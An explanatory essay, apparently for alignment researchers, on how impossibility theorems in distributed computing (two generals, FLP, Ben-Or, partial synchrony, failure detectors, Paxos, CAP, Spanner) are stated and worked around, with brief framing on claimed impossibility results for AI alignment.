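# How alignment researchers should read and route around impossibility results

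## What an impossibility theorem says and how people get past one

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no system of a stated kind can meet a stated requirement under stated assumptions. The most famous are Kurt Gödel's theorems in logic, on what a formal system of arithmetic can prove, and Kenneth Arrow's theorem in economics, on what a voting rule can achieve. Computer science also has many. Lynch (1989), in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, counted more than a hundred in distributed computing alone, the study of computers that work together by exchanging messages or sharing memory. Engineers in that field still build banking networks and worldwide databases without contradicting any of these theorems.

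Researchers have since proved, or claimed to prove, limits of the same form on AI alignment. An aligned AI system does what the people it works for would want on reflection, without harming others, and keeps doing so in situations its makers never foresaw and when nobody is checking. This description is too inexact for a proof, so anyone who proves a theorem about alignment has to choose an exact property to represent it, and the theorem holds for that property. For example, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, borrow a definition from game theory, in which a group of systems is aligned if each benefits at least as much from working together as it would if some of them acted out of self-interest. They then ask how to apply this definition to people, whose short-term and long-term values conflict.

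### Requirement, system model, quantifiers

The requirement is the exact property that a system is supposed to have. The system model is everything the theorem assumes about the system, its resources and its environment. Lynch describes how Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard came to separate the two in 1976, when they wanted to prove a small limit on two programs sharing one piece of memory. Earlier papers had proposed algorithms without stating the problem precisely, and each seemed to solve a slightly different version. A proof that no algorithm exists needs a precise statement of the problem because it has to rule out every candidate.

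A small mistake in the requirement can make an impossibility theorem trivial. Suppose a designer requires a system to grant a printer to every program that asks for it, but forgets to require that programs give the printer back. No system can comply, because the first program might keep the printer forever, and the same problem would arise with any shared object, not just in computing.

Readers lose track of a theorem's quantifiers, the "for every" and "there is", more easily than of the rest of the statement. Most impossibility theorems have the form "for every procedure there is a case in which it fails". Such a theorem still allows a procedure that fails once in a billion cases. Few prove the far stronger claim that every procedure fails in every case.

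### The two generals

Two generals camp on opposite sides of an enemy army. They win if both attack, but if only one attacks, the enemy destroys that general's troops. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. Jim Gray told the story in this form in 1978, and *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) describes the problem as the first in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

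Aspnes (2020), in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, gives the exact version, which has three requirements. Both generals must make the same decision (agreement). If both start out wanting the same thing and no messenger gets lost, they must do that thing (validity). Both must decide within a fixed number of rounds of messages (termination). The model assumes that the generals never fail, act in step, and follow deterministic rules, but that any or all of their messages may be lost.

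Suppose some set of rules worked. On a night when both generals want to attack and every messenger arrives, validity makes both attack. If the last messenger to arrive had vanished instead, the general who sent him could not tell the difference and would still attack, and agreement would force the other to attack too. The same reasoning applies as each earlier messenger is removed, so both attack even when no messenger arrives. If one general then wanted to retreat, his colleague, hearing nothing, could not tell and would still attack, so again both must. The same holds when the other general's wish also changes to retreat, and as the messages are restored one by one. Both generals therefore attack on a night when both want to retreat and every messenger gets through, which validity forbids. According to Lynch, all of the hundred-odd proofs rest on the one idea that a participant who sees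 the same thing in two situations behaves the same way in both.

The theorem rules out less in practice than it seems to. Suppose each general sends his wish once, and attacks only if he wants to and has heard that the other wants to. These rules fail only when both want to attack and exactly one of the two messengers gets through. If each messenger independently has a one per cent chance of capture, that happens on about two in a hundred of the nights when both want to attack. The theorem shows that even cleverer rules would still fail in some situation.

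Under a stricter requirement that tolerates no risk, the failure does extend to every case. In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, Halpern and Moses let a general attack only if he is certain that the other will attack with him. Each messenger who arrives adds one layer of knowledge (A knows that B knows that A knows, and so on), but a guaranteed joint attack needs all the layers at once, a condition known as common knowledge. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *Common knowledge revisited*, state that if neither general attacks when no message gets through, any correct set of rules keeps both from ever attacking, even on a night when every messenger arrives.

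### Safety, liveness and the worst case

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Both are technical terms, much narrower than "AI safety". For example, a rule that a program never prints the letter q is a safety property.

In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Alpern and Schneider made the distinction precise. They treat a run of a program as an endless sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that comply with it. A run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable moment, such as when two programs write to the same record at once, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair the violation. A liveness property can still be satisfied however a run begins. For example, a program that has run for a year without finishing may still finish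 tomorrow. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property, in this sense, is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property.

The distinction between safety and liveness is sometimes unintuitive. *Safety and Liveness Properties* (Computer Things, 2020) points out that "the system eventually answers" is liveness, but "the system answers within 100 milliseconds" is safety, since the violation is final at millisecond 101. The same newsletter observes that a system that does nothing never does anything bad or anything good. (Deadlines are an exception, since an idle system misses them.) For example, generals who always retreat never disagree, and an AI model that refuses every request gives no dangerous instructions. Many impossibility theorems concern a combination of demands, each easy to meet without the other.

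Most impossibility theorems also concern worst-case guarantees, which must hold for every allowed input and environment, however unlikely or hostile. Theorists picture an adversary who decides which messages get lost and always chooses the most damaging ones. Brcic and Yampolskiy take this to be the standard for AI safety as well, with an ideal adversary. To refute such a guarantee, a proof needs only one failing case for each procedure, and that case may hardly ever occur.

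### Ways past a theorem

Nobody gets past a sound theorem by refuting it. People alter what it is about.

Changing the model means replacing the theorem's assumptions with ones under which the requirement can be met. If the generals have a telephone line that never fails, their problem disappears. "Weakening a theorem's assumptions" in this way means assuming more about the world. The theorem assumed that any messenger might vanish, and whoever drops that assumption is asserting that messengers arrive. If the enemy cuts the line, the original theorem applies again and the generals' plan no longer protects them. People who prove impossibility theorems try to make their proofs hold under the most favorable conditions they can, which leaves fewer ways to escape the result by assuming more. Lynch recalls doing this with the FLP theorem, about agreement among computers that may crash. She and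 her co-authors noticed afterwards that their proof still held if a computer could broadcast a message to all the others in a single step.

A milder version restricts the cases the promise covers. The generals might promise agreement only for nights when the enemy captures at most three messengers. If each general then sends four messengers with the same message, both know that at least one will get through. They are now betting that the enemy won't capture more than three.

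Randomizing lets a system meet the requirement with a stated probability. For the generals, Varghese and Lynch found a method that takes R rounds, which Aspnes sets out step by step. One general draws a secret whole number between 1 and R, the key, and includes it in his messages. Each general also keeps a count of how far the confirmations have gone. His count is 1 when he has heard from the other, 2 when he has heard that the other's count has reached 1, and so on. After the last round, a general attacks if he knows the key, his count is at least as large as the key, and both of them wanted to attack. Whichever messengers the enemy captures, the two counts end up at most one apart. The generals therefore disagree only if the key equals the larger count, which has a probability of at most 1/R.

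For decades the best known lower limit on this risk was slightly smaller, 1/(R+1). Lehnherr and Rajsbaum closed the gap in June 2026 by proving that no method with R rounds can get the risk below 1/R, in the version where both generals must retreat if either wants to. Getting the risk down to one in a million therefore takes a million rounds. The calculation assumes that the enemy cannot see the key, so the generals are now betting on that instead. An enemy who reads the messages can make disagreement certain by waiting until one general's count has reached the key and the other's has not, then capturing every messenger from that point on.

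The 1/R probability comes from the general's own draw, so it holds for every pattern of captures. The figure of two nights in a hundred for the simple rules above depends on a guess about how often the enemy catches a messenger. In *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, Halpern warns that this probability is often very hard to determine in the real situations the story represents.

Another way past an impossibility theorem is to add information or resources. If one of three computers may lie, no method guarantees that the two honest ones will agree. Aspnes notes that agreement becomes possible once the computers can sign their messages with signatures nobody can forge, because a liar can then no longer misreport what another computer said. Fagin and colleagues give an example where the added resource is a shared clock. Two people exchange messages that always arrive within a known maximum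 delay. If the messages carry no sending time, the two never reach common knowledge that a message was sent, even if the maximum delay is a nanosecond. With a shared clock and the sending time written on the message, they have common knowledge as soon as the maximum delay has passed. These fixes assume that nobody forges a signature and that the clocks agree.

Last, one can change the goal to one that can be met. In *The Essential Nancy Lynch*, Brooker picks out a favourite example, in which computers that cannot be sure of settling on exactly the same number can still be sure of finishing with numbers arbitrarily close to each other. That is as good as agreement for two thermometers, but it does not help two generals, since there is nothing halfway between attacking and retreating. If messengers always arrive within the hour, the generals could settle for attacking within an hour of each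 other, but this is only useful if one army can hold out alone for that long. If it cannot, they have abandoned the original requirement, because they can meet the new goal and still lose the army.

### What such results are good for

Lynch asked bluntly in her survey what impossibility proofs are good for, since they do not let a computer do anything new. Her most obvious answer was that people can learn from them when to stop trying to devise or improve an algorithm. She doubted that system developers would stop, but she did not think them obstinate, because they usually have some flexibility in their goals and may settle for a system that works with high enough probability. The theorem then makes them state more clearly what their system does.

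Lynch had seen this happen with the FLP theorem. After learning of it, some designers stated which behaviour their systems could not achieve and which weaker guarantee they offered instead. In one case, the designers were surprised to find that the guarantee they believed their system provided was impossible. They corrected the claim and kept the project. Lynch does not name the system, so this is an anecdote, but alignment researchers might hope for the same kind of outcome, where learning of a theorem leads people to correct a false description of a system that is otherwise worth building.

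She also warns in her survey about limits that people believe in but have not proved. She estimated that her intuition about whether a task was possible was wrong about half the time. She and her colleagues once tried to prove that n programs cannot share a resource fairly unless their shared memory can take at least n different values, which seemed very likely. Their failed attempts led them to an algorithm that needed only about half as many values. She advised alternating between work on an impossibility proof and work on an algorithm, in case the task turned out to be possible.

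### Five kinds of result about AI

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort the impossibility results that bear on AI by the mechanism behind them. Deduction results, such as Gödel's theorems, limit what anyone can prove with certainty. Indistinguishability results apply where different inner workings produce the same observable data, so no amount of that data is enough to tell them apart. Induction results concern the many theories that fit any finite body of experience. Trade-off results, such as Arrow's theorem, show that several desirable properties cannot all hold together. Intractability results cover tasks that are possible in principle but would take too much time, memory or computing power.

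The class of an impossibility result suggests which way past it is worth trying. A faster computer may help with intractability but not with indistinguishability, which calls for a new kind of observation or an extra assumption. A trade-off usually means choosing which property to give up. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the limits of deduction rule out 100 per cent guarantees, but this leaves open how much a weaker guarantee is worth.

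Their catalogue includes both theorems and weaker claims, and they label which is which. They list Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people target it, as unproved. They list the "uncontrollability of AI" as proved, but without full rigour and only under degenerate conditions.

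## The FLP theorem: agreement among computers that may crash

Suppose five computers each keep a copy of a bank's records, and a customer transfers some money. The computers must all record the transfer or all discard it, so that their copies still match. Database designers call this the transaction commit problem. It is one form of the consensus problem, in which several computers each start with a value, 0 or 1, and must all agree on one of the two.

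Aspnes's *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* gives the three requirements in the form most researchers now use. Agreement means that no two computers decide on different values. Validity means that the value they decide on is one some computer started with. Termination means that every computer that keeps working eventually decides. A computer cannot change its decision once it has made one. Agreement and validity are safety properties, and termination is a liveness property.

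In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no protocol (set of rules for the computers) can meet all three requirements if the computers are deterministic and have no clocks, and one of them may crash. The theorem is called FLP, after their initials.

### What the theorem assumes

A deterministic computer's next step depends only on its starting value and the messages it has received. The theorem assumes no limit on how long a message may take or how much slower one computer may run than another. At most one computer may crash, meaning it stops without warning and never restarts. A computer waiting for an answer therefore cannot tell whether the other has crashed or is only slow.

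The model's other assumptions make agreement easier. Unlike in the two generals problem, every message arrives exactly once and undamaged, although it may arrive late and out of order. No computer sends false information, and each has unlimited memory. Fischer and colleagues also use a weaker set of requirements than the three above. They require only that some computer eventually decides, and they replace validity with the condition that both 0 and 1 are possible outcomes. If no protocol can meet these weaker requirements, none can solve the full problem.

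By the FLP theorem, any protocol that never allows disagreement and can reach either outcome has at least one run in which no computer ever decides. The theorem does not establish how likely such a run is.

### The proof

A configuration consists of the internal state of every computer at a given moment and all the messages still in transit. Fischer and colleagues call a configuration bivalent if both outcomes are still possible, depending on the order in which computers act and messages arrive. Otherwise the outcome is settled, even if no computer can yet determine it. They suppose that some protocol works and then build an endless run in which every configuration is bivalent.

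The first step is to show that at least one starting point is bivalent. If none were, the starting values would always determine the outcome. With three computers, 000 would lead to 0 and 111 to 1, by validity. Somewhere along the chain 000, 001, 011, 111, the outcome would therefore switch between two neighbours, which differ in only one computer's value. If that computer stays silent, the other two must decide without it, because it may have crashed. They have the same information in both cases, so they make the same decision, which contradicts the switch.

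Suppose the system is in a bivalent configuration and a message *m* is waiting for computer P. Fischer and colleagues show that a scheduler that controls the order of events can always deliver *m*, perhaps after some other events, and still leave the system bivalent.

Suppose the scheduler could not. Then delivering *m* would settle the outcome no matter when it happened. Since both outcomes are still possible, delivering *m* would lead to 0 at some moments and to 1 at others, and there would be a single event *s* that changes which outcome results. Say that delivering *m* just before *s* leads to 0, and just after *s* leads to 1.

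If *s* happens at a computer other than P, delivering *m* before *s* gives the same configuration as delivering it after *s*. This configuration would have to lead to both 0 and 1.

So *s* must happen at P itself. Suppose P pauses before either event. The others must decide without P, because they cannot distinguish a slow computer from a crashed one. If they decide on 0 and P was only slow, P can resume with *s* first and *m* second. That leads to 1, although a computer has already irrevocably decided on 0. If the others decide on 1 instead, delivering *m* first gives the same contradiction.

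The scheduler can now take the computers in turn, delivering the oldest message waiting for each while keeping the system bivalent. Every message arrives and every computer keeps working, but no computer ever decides.

No computer crashes in this run. The proof needs only the possibility of a crash, because the protocol must then be able to finish without any given computer, a requirement the proof uses twice. Fischer and colleagues confirm that this possibility matters by giving a protocol that always reaches a decision if a majority of the computers are alive at the start and none crashes later. It works even though no computer knows in advance which others are dead. Each computer first waits until it has heard from enough others to make up a majority, counting itself. After that it waits only for computers that someone has heard from, which is safe because those will not crash.

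Every commit protocol then in use seemed to have a "window of vulnerability", an interval in which one slow computer could hold up all the others indefinitely. The theorem shows that, under its assumptions, every possible commit protocol has such a window, as database designers had already suspected.

Fischer and colleagues left open the possibility of achieving consensus in practice. They called for "more refined models of distributed computing", with realistic assumptions about timing, and for "less stringent requirements on the solution", such as requiring termination only with probability 1. By the time the journal article appeared, other researchers had made progress in both directions.

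### Tossing coins

In *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, Ben-Or (1983) kept the assumptions about messages and crashes but let the computers toss coins. His protocol works as long as fewer than half of the computers crash.

Five computers, A to E, work in rounds of two stages, and at most one of them may crash. In the first stage, each computer sends its current value to all five, itself included, and waits for four such messages, since the fifth may never come. If at least three of the four contain the same value, it proposes that value to all five in the second stage. Otherwise it sends a blank. It then waits for four second-stage messages. If two or more of them propose a value, the computer decides on that value. If only one does, the computer adopts that value for the next round. If all four are blank, it tosses a coin to choose its next value.

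Suppose A and B start with 0 while C, D and E start with 1, and E's messages are slow. A, B, C and D each count the values from A to D, which are two 0s and two 1s. E counts its own value and those of A, B and C, which are also two 0s and two 1s. So all five send blanks and toss coins.

Five fair coins all agree once in every 16 tosses on average, because the first may land either way and the other four must match it. When they agree, all five computers decide in the next round. A four-to-one split is also enough, because any four of the five messages then include at least three with the majority value, so every computer proposes that value and decides. Twelve of the 32 possible results are at least this lopsided, so the computers need fewer than three tosses each on average, as long as all five toss each time. In *Distributed Consensus*, Brooker simulated 100,000 runs with five computers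 and one fault. He found the number of rounds surprisingly low, and many runs finished in the first.

Larger groups can take far longer. Ben-Or warned that the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially with the number of computers. Fifty fair coins tossed together, for example, all match about once in 560 trillion tries. He also proved that, if the computers work in step, the expected number of rounds stays constant when the number of possible crashes is at most around the square root of the number of computers. This is because the coin tosses typically give one side a lead of about that size, which a few missing messages cannot hide.

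These averages also depend on how much the scheduler knows. A scheduler who sees every coin as it lands can use the results to decide which messages to delay. Ben-Or's protocol still finishes in that case, but no one proved this for more than 15 years, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *Asynchronous Agreement Part Two* (2022). *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm* (Aguilera and Toueg, 2012) gives the full proof. It takes the rounds in pairs and shows that, whatever the scheduler does, some sequence of coin results forces a decision. For five computers, a pair of rounds involves at most ten tosses, so the chance of the right sequence is at least 1 in 1,024. The average is therefore at most about two thousand rounds.

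Aguilera and Toueg prove that giving all the computers one common coin can make things worse, even though it stops them from getting different results. With three computers and one possible crash, a scheduler who sees everything can hold one computer back until the coin for the next round has landed, then steer that computer to the opposite value. From some starting values, this prevents a decision forever with probability at least one half. The common coin is safe against such a scheduler only if fewer than a third of the computers may crash.

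Agreement in Ben-Or's protocol does not depend on how the coin flips turn out. In the example, the computers cannot propose both 0 and 1 in the same round, because each proposal needs three matching first-stage values out of five and each computer sends the same value to everyone. If one computer sees two proposals for 1 and decides on 1, every other computer sees at least one of those proposals, because it misses at most one message. The others then adopt 1, and all of them decide on it in the next round.

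Only termination has become weaker. Aspnes explains why there must still be runs that never end. If every possible sequence of coin results led to a decision, a designer could replace the coins with one fixed sequence and get a deterministic protocol that contradicts the FLP theorem. Together, the endless runs have probability zero.

Relaxing agreement in the same way would gain nothing. If two computers ever disagree, they do so after a finite number of tosses, and every finite series of tosses has a probability above zero. Requiring agreement "with probability 1" is therefore the same as requiring it in every run. A protocol could allow a small chance of disagreement, as the random method for the two generals does, but Ben-Or's protocol works without one.

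Ben-Or's result doesn't contradict FLP, because the theorem concerns deterministic computers, which Ben-Or's are not. Brooker jokes that a press release could still have announced the result as a new algorithm that proves FLP wrong.

### Delays that are bounded from some unknown moment

Real computers have clocks, and most messages arrive quickly, so a protocol could set a fixed deadline and treat any computer that misses it as crashed. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer point out in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* that if the deadline is too short, the protocol may soon count every computer as faulty. The requirements don't restrict what faulty computers decide, so they would then guarantee nothing.

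"Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony" (1988) proposed two assumptions between "all delays have a known limit" and "delays have no limit". Under the first, a limit exists but the designer does not know it. Under the second, the designer knows the limit, but it holds only after some moment called the global stabilization time. Until then, messages may arrive late or never. No computer can tell when that moment has come, and a protocol has to work however late it comes.

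Earlier, Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer, in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus*, had studied which timing conditions make consensus possible. Dwork and colleagues cite their finding that a limit on message delays is not enough if some computers may run arbitrarily slowly, and that a limit on relative speeds is not enough without one on delays. The weaker assumption of 1988 can cover both at once, with the same number of tolerated faults as when only message delays are uncertain. These are the smallest numbers of computers that can tolerate *t* faulty ones under a deterministic protocol:

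| Type of fault | Known limit on delays from the start | Limit holds from an unknown moment | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | no minimum | 2*t* + 1 | impossible |
| Failure to send or receive some messages | no minimum | 2*t* + 1 | impossible |
| Arbitrary behaviour, with unforgeable signatures | no minimum | 3*t* + 1 | impossible |
| Arbitrary behaviour, without signatures | 3*t* + 1 | 3*t* + 1 | impossible |

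Three computers can therefore tolerate one crash and five can tolerate two, but four are needed to tolerate one computer that sends false messages. Signatures reduce the number of computers needed when delays have a known limit, but not in this setting.

Computers cannot guarantee agreement if half of them may crash. Suppose two of four computers may crash, and the network delays all messages between one pair and the other. Each pair must eventually decide alone, because the other may have crashed. If one pair started with 0 and the other with 1, they reach different decisions. Ben-Or pointed out that letting the computers flip coins does not help either.

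The protocol for crashes works by locking values. The computers take turns leading. With five computers and up to two crashes, the leader asks the others which values they can accept, and proposes one that at least three accept. Each computer that receives the proposal locks the value and confirms. After three confirmations, the leader decides. From then on, at least three computers hold a lock on that value, so at most two can accept a different one, which is too few for a later leader to propose it. A computer releases its lock only when it learns that another computer locked a different value in the same turn or a later one, which cannot happen once a leader has decided. After stabilization, every working computer decides within 24 rounds of messages if there are five computers, and each additional computer adds four rounds to that limit.

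If the network never stabilizes, the computers may never decide, but they still cannot disagree. Dwork and colleagues give a short proof of this for any protocol that is correct under their assumption that the network eventually stabilizes. Suppose two computers disagreed during a period of unpredictable delays. The disagreement would have happened at some definite moment, and the network could still have stabilized afterwards. That run would have satisfied the assumption, so a correct protocol could not have allowed the disagreement. The argument works for any safety property, but not for a liveness property such as termination.

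The network need not stay well behaved forever. A calm period long enough for the computers to finish will do.

### Unreliable hints about crashes

The difficulty behind the FLP theorem is that nobody can tell a crashed computer from a slow one. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg asked how much information about crashes would be enough to solve consensus. They gave each computer a failure detector, a component that lists the computers it suspects of having crashed. The list may be wrong, may change at any time, and may differ between computers.

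A detector that suspects every computer catches every crash but is useless, so Chandra and Toueg needed two conditions. Completeness requires that, for each crashed computer, at least one working computer eventually suspects it permanently. Accuracy requires that, from some moment on, at least one working computer is suspected by no working computer. The detector may go on wrongly suspecting and clearing all the other working computers forever. These two weak conditions are enough for consensus, provided that a majority of the computers keep working. They are also in a sense necessary, because any detector that makes consensus possible can be used to build one that meets both.

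In their protocol for when a majority of computers keep working, the computers first pool their lists, so that every working computer comes to suspect every crashed one. They then take turns to lead, as before. Each computer sends the leader its current value and the round in which it adopted it. The leader waits for a majority of these messages, picks the most recently adopted value and sends it to everyone. Each computer answers yes if this proposal arrives, or no if its detector first reports that the leader has crashed. The leader waits for answers from a majority and, if they are all yes, announces the decision.

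*Failure detectors*, Harvard lecture notes from 2026, points out that the protocol needs the detector only when everyone is waiting for the leader's proposal. In every other step, the leader waits for messages from any majority, and a majority is always there to send them. Completeness ensures that nobody waits forever for a dead leader. Accuracy ensures that the lead eventually passes to a computer nobody suspects, and that round succeeds. Wrongly suspecting a healthy leader may waste a round, but it cannot produce two different decisions, because any two majorities share a member, so the later leader will hear of the earlier value.

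In practice, most failure detectors rely on timeouts. Each computer regularly sends a message to show that it is running. If one stays quiet for too long, the others suspect it has crashed. If they then hear from it, they stop suspecting it and wait longer the next time. Under the FLP theorem's assumptions, this method isn't guaranteed to work, because delays could keep outgrowing the timeouts. Chandra and Toueg assume that in many real networks the delays eventually stop doing so, at least for one computer and for long enough to reach a decision. If that assumption fails, the computers may never decide, but they will never reach different decisions.

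Chandra and Toueg contrast this with Isis, an earlier toolkit for building fault-tolerant programs. When Isis wrongly suspected that a computer had crashed, it forced that computer to crash, so to the programs running on Isis, its failure detector never appeared to make a mistake.

### Paxos

*Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport, 2001) describes a consensus protocol that many working systems use. Some computers propose values, and others, called acceptors, accept them. One computer can do both. Each proposal has its own number, and a value is chosen once a majority of the acceptors have accepted the same proposal.

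Before making a proposal, a proposer sends the proposal's number to a majority of the acceptors. Each replies with a promise to accept no proposal with a lower number, and reports the highest-numbered proposal it has accepted, if any. An acceptor that has already promised a higher number can ignore the request. If the replies report any accepted proposals, the proposer must propose the value from the highest-numbered one. Otherwise, it may propose a value of its own.

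Suppose acceptors A, B and C have accepted proposal 1, "record the transfer", and the proposer then crashes before announcing the result. A second proposer is about to propose discarding the transfer. It first sends the number 2 to C, D and E. C reports that it has accepted "record the transfer", so the second proposer must now propose the same. This would happen with any three of the five acceptors, because at least one would be A, B or C.

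Paxos can still stall, as the theorem implies. One proposer collects promises for number 1. Before it can finish, another collects promises for number 2, so the acceptors refuse proposal 1. The first then collects promises for number 3, which blocks proposal 2, and the two can continue this way forever. The remedy is to elect a single leader to make all the proposals. Lamport notes that, because of the FLP theorem, a reliable election needs either randomness or real time, such as timeouts. If the election fails and two computers both act as leader, they may block each other's proposals, but at most one value is ever chosen.

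Google built Paxos into Chubby, a service that lets programs agree on which of them may use a shared resource. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* separates safety from liveness in the same way. Paxos maintains safety without any assumptions about timing, and clocks are needed only to ensure liveness. The paper adds that every working protocol Chubby's designers had come across for this kind of consensus had Paxos at its core.

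Designers of such systems keep the safety property regardless of timing and give up guaranteed progress. Fischer and colleagues' theorem meant they had to give up something, but it didn't determine what. A bank can accept this choice because a transfer that hangs for a minute does less damage than conflicting account records. It would be a poor choice for a system in which waiting is dangerous, such as an aircraft's controls. Anyone who wants to apply the pattern to AI therefore needs an exact description of the event that must never happen, and a way for the system to stop without doing harm.

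Even the safety property depends on assumptions, though not about time. Paxos requires that no computer sends false messages and that an acceptor that crashes and restarts still has a record of its promises and the proposals it has accepted. If C had lost its record of proposal 1 in the example above, the second proposer would have received no report of an earlier value and could have had the transfer discarded, although a majority had already accepted it. Before sending an answer, an acceptor therefore writes it to storage that survives a crash.

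## The CAP theorem for databases and the three-way trade-offs claimed for AI

The FLP theorem assumes that messages may arrive late but always arrive. The CAP theorem covers networks that can lose messages, and its task is to store a value so that people can read it back, which is provably easier than consensus. In 2000 Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, conjectured that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and tolerance of network partitions all at once. In 2002 Gilbert and Lynch defined the three terms precisely and proved the conjecture in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*.

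### The theorem

Consistency means the service behaves as if one computer kept a single copy of the data and handled requests one at a time. Once a write has finished, every read that starts later must return the new value or a newer one. Availability means every request that reaches a working server eventually gets a response, even if that server has lost contact with all the others. The definition sets no deadline for the response. A partition splits the servers into groups, and every message sent from one group to another is lost.

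Suppose a bank keeps its list of stolen cards on two servers, one in London and one in Sydney, and the link between them fails. A shop asks the Sydney server about a card that nobody has reported stolen. Availability requires the server to answer, and consistency requires the answer to be "valid". Now suppose the owner had reported the card stolen in London a minute before the shop asked, and the London server had confirmed the report, as availability requires. The Sydney server has received the same messages as in the first case, so it again answers "valid". This answer violates consistency because the shop asked after London had confirmed the report.

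Clocks and known time limits make consensus possible when computers crash, but they do not remove the bank's trade-off. Gilbert and Lynch proved the same result for servers that have clocks and a network that delivers each message within a known time or not at all. They also note that requiring a response to almost every request, as Brewer originally did, rather than to every request does not change the result if arbitrary failures can occur.

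Clocks do help in a narrower way. Without them, a server cannot tell a lost message from a slow one, so a service that always answers will sometimes give an out-of-date answer even when the network loses nothing. With clocks, a server can wait as long as a round trip could take and then conclude that a message is lost. The service can therefore limit out-of-date answers to cases where messages are lost.

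Gilbert and Lynch formalized this as a weaker goal, "Delayed-t consistency". Once the network has gone longer than a time *t* without losing a message, every later read must take account of all writes that finished before that period began. For the bank, this limits how long the thief can keep using the card after engineers repair the link, but not how long the link stays down.

### Why "pick two of three" misleads

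In the CAP theorem, consistency and availability are requirements on the service, while partitions are part of the system model. The popular reading of Brewer's conjecture treats all three as design choices, so that a designer picks two and builds a CA, CP or AP system. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (Kleppmann, 2015) recommends saying that an algorithm "assumes that partitions may occur" rather than that it provides partition tolerance. A designer who drops this assumption is only assuming instead that the network won't partition, which may be wrong.

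Some vendors nonetheless advertised their databases as CA. Hale (2010), in *You Can't Sacrifice Partition Tolerance*, replied that such a database needs a network that never drops a message and machines that never fail. If each of 40 machines has a 99.9 per cent chance of running for some period without failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 4 per cent. Hale gave the example of three servers, with C cut off from A and B, and a write arriving at C. Either C accepts the write and A and B do not receive it, or C refuses it and the client may have no other server to send it to.

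Hale, though a careful defender of the theorem, also misapplied it by counting a crashed machine as a kind of partition. A crashed machine receives no requests, so it cannot give a wrong answer, and the other machines can continue consistently without it. Hale corrected the mistake two weeks later, after the database researcher Michael Stonebraker pointed it out.

Brewer conceded in 2012 that "two of three" had always been misleading. He argued that partitions are rare and that a service has little reason to give up anything while its network is whole. During a partition, the service can choose between consistency and availability separately for each operation. For example, an online shop can accept an order during the partition and charge the customer's card afterward. He also treated all three properties as matters of degree.

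Kleppmann objects to that last step. In Gilbert and Lynch's theorem, a property either holds or does not. Nobody has stated the version that allows degrees precisely enough to prove or disprove it, so he calls it "at best, a rule of thumb".

He also criticizes the exact version. Availability sets no deadline, so the London server could wait to send its confirmation until the link is working again. If every partition eventually ends, the service would then be both consistent and "available". The theorem therefore needs partitions that may last forever, but then even the much weaker promise that all copies will eventually match is impossible. The definition of availability also exempts failed servers, so a protocol could meet it by crashing all of them.

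Kleppmann repairs the theorem and finds the repaired version "arguably not a very interesting or insightful result". He prefers to ask how response times depend on network delay. Consistency in the CAP sense makes both reads and writes wait for a time proportional to that delay. Neither has to wait for the network under a weaker guarantee called causal consistency, which ensures, for example, that nobody sees a reply before the message it answers.

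In *Let's Consign CAP to the Cabinet of Curiosities* (2024), Brooker went further and called the theorem nearly irrelevant to almost all engineers who build cloud systems. In his example, six clients can reach a majority of the servers and a seventh cannot. The six can read and write consistently, but the system is unavailable by Gilbert and Lynch's definition because a working server on the minority side must refuse the seventh client's writes. In practice, cloud providers can usually route that client to the majority side. Brooker builds databases at Amazon Web Services, where engineers have plenty of spare routes. He accepts that the theorem matters for phones and remote sensors, which may have only one connection, or none.

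### Choosing what to give up

Gilbert and Lynch's *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* presents the theorem as one case of a wider conflict between safety (here, consistency) and liveness (here, availability) in unreliable systems. It then describes how designers deal with that conflict.

Some systems guarantee consistency and make the service as available as they can. This approach suits servers in a single data centre, where partitions are rare, and Google's lock service Chubby uses it. Other systems guarantee a response and make it as up to date as they can. Companies such as Akamai keep copies of web pages on servers around the world, and a reader may see a slightly old version. An old photograph on a news site does little harm, but an old list of stolen cards does the harm that consistency was meant to prevent, so the bank could not use this design without giving up its requirement.

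Many designers therefore choose between consistency and availability separately for each kind of data. In an online shop, the shopping cart always responds but occasionally loses an item, the stock count may be a little out of date, and the billing records have to be right. The choice can also change over time. An airline can take bookings using stale data while a plane is mostly empty, because a few unseen reservations won't overfill it, then require fresher data as the seats run out. Gilbert and Lynch point out that such a system as a whole guarantees neither consistency nor availability, and that it is not always clear what it does guarantee.

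### Spanner

Spanner, Google's worldwide database, is strictly a CP system. Copies of the data use Paxos to agree on each update, and if a partition leaves one side without a majority of a group's copies, updates on that side stop. Google still describes Spanner as both consistent and highly available. Brewer, by then a vice-president at Google, called it "effectively CA" in 2017, while noting that he was biased and had not built it himself.

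This rarely happens. Spanner was available to Google's internal users more than 99.999 per cent of the time, which means at most about five minutes of downtime a year. Only 7.6 per cent of incidents (counted by number, not severity) involved the network. Users caused 52.5 per cent, for example by overloading the system, and software bugs caused 13.3 per cent. Bugs had also caused the two biggest outages. No incident had separated one large set of data-centre clusters from another. Google runs its own private network, and each data centre typically has at least three independent fibres into it.

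Spanner uses its clocks, which rely on GPS receivers and atomic clocks, mainly to order transactions and to give every reader a consistent view of the database at a chosen moment. Many people credit the clocks for Spanner's apparent escape from the CAP theorem, but Gilbert and Lynch's theorem for servers with clocks rules out that explanation.

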